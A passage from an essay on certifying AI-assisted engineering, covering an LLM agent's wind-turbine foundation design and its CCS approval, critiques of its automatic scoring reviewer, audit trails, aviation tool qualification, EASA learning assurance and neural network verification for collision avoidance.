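5. A simulation program called Zwind calculates how the wind, waves, mooring lines and structure act on each other, both in normal operation and in extreme seas.

The limits are ordinary engineering ones. The platform may tilt by no more than 5° on average and 10° at worst. No part may carry more than its allowable load. The structure's natural sway frequency must not be one that the turning rotor would excite. The steel's calculated fatigue life must be at least 75 years, three times the 25-year design life.

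If a program crashes or a result breaks a limit, the system picks a correction from a predefined set, such as rebuilding part of the mesh or changing a wall thickness, and runs that stage again. The language model can't override a failed strength check, because a solver calculates the result and a fixed rule compares it with the limit.

Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers worked on for two years. The agent's foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a saving of 8.1%, or 450 tonnes in all.

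They also report that the cost fell by 8.1%, from 19,800 to 18,197 yuan per kilowatt. Multiplying 19,800 by 255.5/278 gives 18,197 to the nearest yuan, so someone seems to have scaled the cost from the weight of the steel instead of estimating it separately. If so, a lighter foundation would look cheaper even if its joints were harder to weld. The comparison isn't independent either, since TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper.

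### Three rounds of questions

The team sent its best candidate to the China Classification Society (CCS) with the documents any designer would send, including drawings, stability calculations for the intact and damaged hull, and reports on motion, strength and moorings.

A panel of CCS experts replied with three rounds of questions. The first covered the reasons for the overall design and whether the team had justified its design basis and stability calculations. The second dealt with strength, fatigue under combined loads and compliance with the codes. The third covered the moorings, the layout of key components and how loads travel through the structure in extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and revised the design, and CCS then issued its certificate.

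In Yu and colleagues' account, none of these questions was about why the language model had chosen one action over another. But CCS did want reasons for the form, as well as supporting calculations. A design team can supply such reasons afterward by showing what a component does and what would happen without it, even if that isn't why the search put it there.

The certificate is an Approval in Principle, which confirms that a design at the concept or preliminary stage is feasible and complies with the rules relevant to that stage. It doesn't cover the detailed design, fabrication or installation, and the foundation will need further approvals before anyone can use it.

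The system doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the structure in the yard, and Yu and colleagues leave all detailed design and construction to people. They also say that breaking waves and slamming forces ultimately require wave basin tests or computationally demanding flow simulations. Fatigue cracks often start at welds, so nobody has yet designed some of the places most likely to fail. The Sleipner A platform sank partly because small steel bars in a wall were slightly too short, and a concept review would probably not have covered that detail.

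### Does one approval validate the automatic reviewer?

An agent can generate thousands of candidates, and no classification society would examine them all. The system therefore has an automatic reviewer, which gives each candidate a score out of 100. The search can stop only when a candidate reaches 85, with no part of the score below 60. The score is a weighted average of five others:

S = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life

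Yu and colleagues calibrated each part on 11 real floating wind projects. The candidate they sent to CCS scored 91 and was approved. They argue that this approval shows that the reviewer is "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

One approval can't show that designs scoring above 85 would usually win approval. If only half of them could, a single submission would still succeed half the time. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of them would pass, the team would need 29 approvals in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Also, CCS approved a revised version of the design the team submitted, and the score of 91 belongs to the original.

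The score also measures the wrong things for certification. Steel and cost make up 55% of it, but a classification society doesn't reject a foundation for being heavy. A design with full marks for capacity, steel and cost but only the minimum of 60 each for construction and fatigue would score 88.

The choice of 85 makes the claim even harder to defend. It is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved designs would fall short of it. A threshold that most approved designs fail does not mark the line between approval and rejection, and a set of approved projects can't show what a rejected one would score. An owner may well still want a design that beats most of its predecessors.

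As further evidence, Yu and colleagues scored the same projects against published classification rules and compared the two sets of scores. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 would mean that both methods put the projects in the same order. With only 11 projects, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. They also report that the two scores agreed closely for 89% of projects. That is impossible with 11 projects, since 9 would be 82% and 10 would be 91%, but it would fit 49 out of 55 if they counted each project's five scores separately. The same team did both sets of scoring, so the comparison includes no judgement by a regulator.

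In a better test, certifiers would review several designs that scored above and below 85 without knowing the scores. If they approved designs that scored 70 as often as designs that scored 90, the score would not predict approval.

None of this makes the foundation unsafe. The system checks strength, tilt and fatigue separately with solvers, and CCS examined the results. The reviewer is a reasonable way to choose which candidate to submit, but it would be dangerous for a company to skip the outside review because a candidate scored 85.

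### What an audit trail has to hold

The team could answer CCS quickly because the system had kept its records. According to Yu and colleagues, they could trace each question to the exact step that had produced the figure in doubt. The foundation suggests five kinds of record that an audit trail needs:

| Record | Example from the foundation | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The owner's request, the sea conditions, and the specification the model wrote from them | Whether the model dropped or changed a requirement |
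| Versions | The exact release of each program, and the language model with its settings | Whether a bug that someone finds later affects this design |
| Solver files | Meshes, loads, supports, material values and raw results | Whether the results follow from the inputs, and what the inputs assume |
| Rejected options | Candidates that lost, runs that crashed, and the corrections that followed | How the system arrived at the winner |
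| Human decisions | Changed priorities, frozen parts of the design, approvals, with names and dates | Who chose what, and when |

Software versions have to be stated exactly. Yu and colleagues list CalculiX 2.21 and Zwind 2.5, but they list their modelling program as "0.21+", which could mean any later release.

Failed runs can reveal more than successful ones, though it is tempting to delete them. A solver of this kind repeats its calculation until the remaining mismatch in the equations falls below a tolerance. If the mismatch stays too large, the system is allowed to relax the tolerance, among other corrections. This is sometimes harmless, but when the solver is failing because the model is bad, a looser tolerance hides the problem. A certifier who has only the final run would see a calculation that finished normally.

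Human decisions are easy to lose as well, because people make them in meetings and emails. Yu and colleagues' system has an optional interface that lets an expert intervene between stages, for instance to freeze part of the design. If no one records who used it and why, a later reader might attribute an engineer's choice to the optimiser and look for the reason there.

The system also stores a SHA-256 hash of each file, a 64-character fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If somebody changes one digit of a wall thickness, the hash changes completely. A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the system recorded it, but not that the file was right. Anyone who can replace both the file and its hash can make an altered file pass the check, so it is safer for someone outside the design team to hold a copy of the hashes.

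The records also have to last. The foundation has a design life of 25 years, so a firm that kept the records only for the ten years British Columbia's regulator requires could lose them before the foundation was halfway through its design life.

### Rerunning the solver and rerunning the model

Keeping only the original request and the name of the language model often won't let someone with doubts reproduce the agent's work by running it again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random. If the model gives "refine the mesh" a probability of 70% and "move the brace" 30%, two runs from the same starting point could differ at the first decision.

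Firms can set the software to always take the most probable option, but the output may still differ between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many users at once may add the same numbers in a different order from one day to the next, and a tiny difference can change which option is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

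Even rare differences make an exact repeat of a 2,000-step run unlikely. Yu and colleagues recommend freezing the tools and running the agent several times with different random seeds. The extra runs show how much the design depends on chance, but they don't recreate the run that produced the original design.

Rerunning a solver on its stored input file is far more dependable than rerunning the language model, and it works even if the model no longer exists. If a firm could keep only one thing besides the finished drawings, it should keep the solver files. A certifier can use them to confirm the results and read the assumptions. The original requirements are the next most important thing to keep, because a solver file shows which loads the agent applied but not which loads the owner asked for.

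### When a software tool needs its own approval

In aviation, DO-178C is the main standard for software that runs on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools engineers use to write and test that software. A tool must be qualified, meaning formally shown to be fit for a particular use, if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. If people still carry out the required checks on the output, the tool doesn't need to be qualified.

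How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. If a tool writes code for software whose failure could cause a crash, and nobody checks that code, the tool needs the strictest of five qualification levels because it could introduce an error. A tool that only tests such code could miss an error but not create one, so it usually needs the lowest level. It moves up one level if engineers use its results to justify skipping another step.

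The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied the same principle to AI in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Tools may not need qualification if someone has "fully and independently verified" their outputs. If people rely on a tool's output without that check, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk.

Under this rule, an engineer may use a completely opaque agent to write flight software, as long as the usual reviews and tests follow. Nobody has to understand the tool, but the checks must "fully" verify its output, which is a strict requirement. A review like the ones in which programmers missed more than half of the errors would not amount to full verification.

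Qualifying a language model at the strictest level looks close to impossible for now. The developer would have to trace the tool's requirements through its design and code, and there is nothing in a model's weights to trace them to. The lowest level is more realistic because it mainly requires a written statement of what the tool should do and tests showing that it does it. A firm might therefore be able to qualify an AI tool that checks designs for a narrow job long before it could qualify one that produces them. The firm would have to freeze the model first, since a qualification applies to one version in one use.

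The automatic reviewer for the wind foundation wouldn't need qualification as long as it only chooses which design goes to CCS, because CCS examines the result. If a company relied on the reviewer's score instead of that examination, it would need much more evidence than 11 projects and one certificate.

Other industries are still working out an equivalent. Thales (2026), the French defence and aerospace company, calls for a standard way to qualify AI engineering tools. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety systems, notes that the draft international standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes the classification society's approach to assessing these systems and includes worked examples of risk assessment.

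### Europe's rules for components that learn

Some neural networks are installed in the aircraft itself, and the usual evidence is not available for them. Engineers assure conventional flight software by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, but a neural network has no such lines. EASA responded with a concept called learning assurance, which was new when Aviation Today (2021) described it. The evidence instead covers the data, the training, and whether the trained model will perform well on data not used in training.

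EASA developed the idea in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper contains a first set of objectives and is not yet definitive guidance. An applicant first defines the conditions in which the component will operate. For the surrogate that predicted beam sag, these would limit spans to 8 m, which would rule out its misleading answer at 12 m. Separate ranges for span and load may not be enough, though. If every long beam in the training data carried a light load, a long beam with a heavy load would be within both ranges but unlike anything in the data.

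The applicant then has to show that the data represent those conditions, that the test data are separate from the training data, and that the model performs well enough. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) uses bootstrapping to put a confidence interval on the performance of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Suppose the requirement is an average error below 2%, and the average over 1,000 test flights is 1.9%. A program draws 1,000 flights at random from that set, with repeats, recalculates the average, and does this thousands of times. If the averages mostly run from 1.7% to 2.1%, the model has passed the test, but the applicant hasn't yet shown that it meets the requirement, because the range extends above 2%.

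Testing alone can't provide enough evidence for the most critical uses. If a system runs for n independent hours without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

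A trained model can also change when engineers install it. Aircraft computers may store its weights with fewer digits than the computers that trained it. The industry's draft standard, ED-324, therefore has two rounds of work, drawn as a W. Engineers first design and validate the model. They then implement it on the target hardware and verify it there, as *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains.

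EASA divides explanations according to who needs them. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to examine how the model behaves and what it did on a particular flight. A pilot needs an explanation short enough to use during the flight. For the weight estimator, that might be the estimate, its margin of error and a warning when conditions fall outside the defined limits. A list of how much each sensor contributed could help the developer find a fault but would distract the pilot.

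The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every neural network. EASA's concept paper instead treats the limits of human understanding as a problem to manage, and has a separate part on reducing the remaining risk. The pilots are right that the "AI" label shouldn't lower the standard of evidence. But they would require people to understand how the system works, even though much of the evidence that authorities accept for other equipment is about performance.

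### What changed in 2026

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA presents them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to Halldale, the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also bar certified systems from learning in service, so any update would have to go through a documented change process. This restriction protects the applicant's evidence, because test results from one set of weights may not hold for another.

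These rules were not final as of autumn 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, had not yet appeared. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had reported that it was due in 2026.

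EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing the industry standard ED-324, planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of December 31, 2026. Applicants today have a fairly clear picture of what EASA will want to see, but no finished rule to comply with.

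### Proving facts about a collision-avoidance network

Mathematics can sometimes cover every input when testing can't. The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the table for horizontal manoeuvres still exceeded 2 GB after engineers had thinned it about 180-fold. The latest version of one flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table, but an imperfect imitation might turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

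These networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, each of which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Here is a network with two of them and an input x between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

Suppose an engineer wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the two limits proves only that y is at most 2. The proof works if the engineer splits the input range in half at x = 0.5. The first unit outputs zero below that point and the second outputs zero above it, so y is never more than 1.

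Verification programs do the same on a larger scale, splitting cases only where bounds aren't enough. The difficulty is the number of possible splits, since the early ACAS Xu networks each had 300 such units, which allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. In 2017 a solver called Reluplex ruled out enough of these at once to settle real questions. The tests covered ten properties, such as whether a network could ever report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Like the equivalence checker for chips, such a solver returns a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

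Some later methods instead follow a whole region of inputs through the network and work out every output it could produce. Researchers used one of these methods to check whether the networks had preserved the structure of the table's advice. Other researchers proved facts about the complete loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and the network advises again. Christensen and colleagues report that a comparison of several methods found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

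Even if all ten properties are proved, the network could still disagree with the table on inputs that none of them covers.

### Handing over to a simpler system

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, study a way to close that gap without making the network perfect. They compare a trained network's advice with the table at every point and save the correct answer in a small store wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system uses the stored answer if there is one for the current situation, and otherwise uses the network. They call the combination a Safety Net.

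Other researchers' earlier networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. In the best new designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the data and the store handles the rest. Together they are almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. A less accurate network would be just as safe, because a bigger store would handle the extra errors.

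The guarantee covers only the points of a grid, and a real aircraft is nearly always between them. The earlier version checked continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter. Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified open-source systems, and the full ones can have up to 10,000 times as many situations. The method also guarantees only that the advice will match the table, so the Safety Net will reproduce any bad advice the table contains.

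It also depends on having a complete table of right answers, which few engineering problems offer. A more general approach, run-time assurance, needs only a limit that the system must not cross and a simple backup that can keep it from doing so. Say a neural network flies a drone at 20 m/s near the edge of its permitted area, and the backup can brake at 4 m/s². Stopping takes

20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m

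If the monitor needs half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 m, so the backup must take over when the drone is 60 m from the edge. This argument holds even if no one can explain the network, because it depends on the position sensor, the monitor and the brakes, all of which engineers can analyse by ordinary means. The 60 m would be wrong in a strong tailwind, however, so somebody still has to decide which conditions the calculation should cover.

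A structure can't use this kind of protection in the same way. A wind turbine can shut down in a storm, but its foundation can't switch to a simpler one. The design process can have a fallback, because a program can check every request before it reaches a surrogate model and send any outside the training range to the solver instead.
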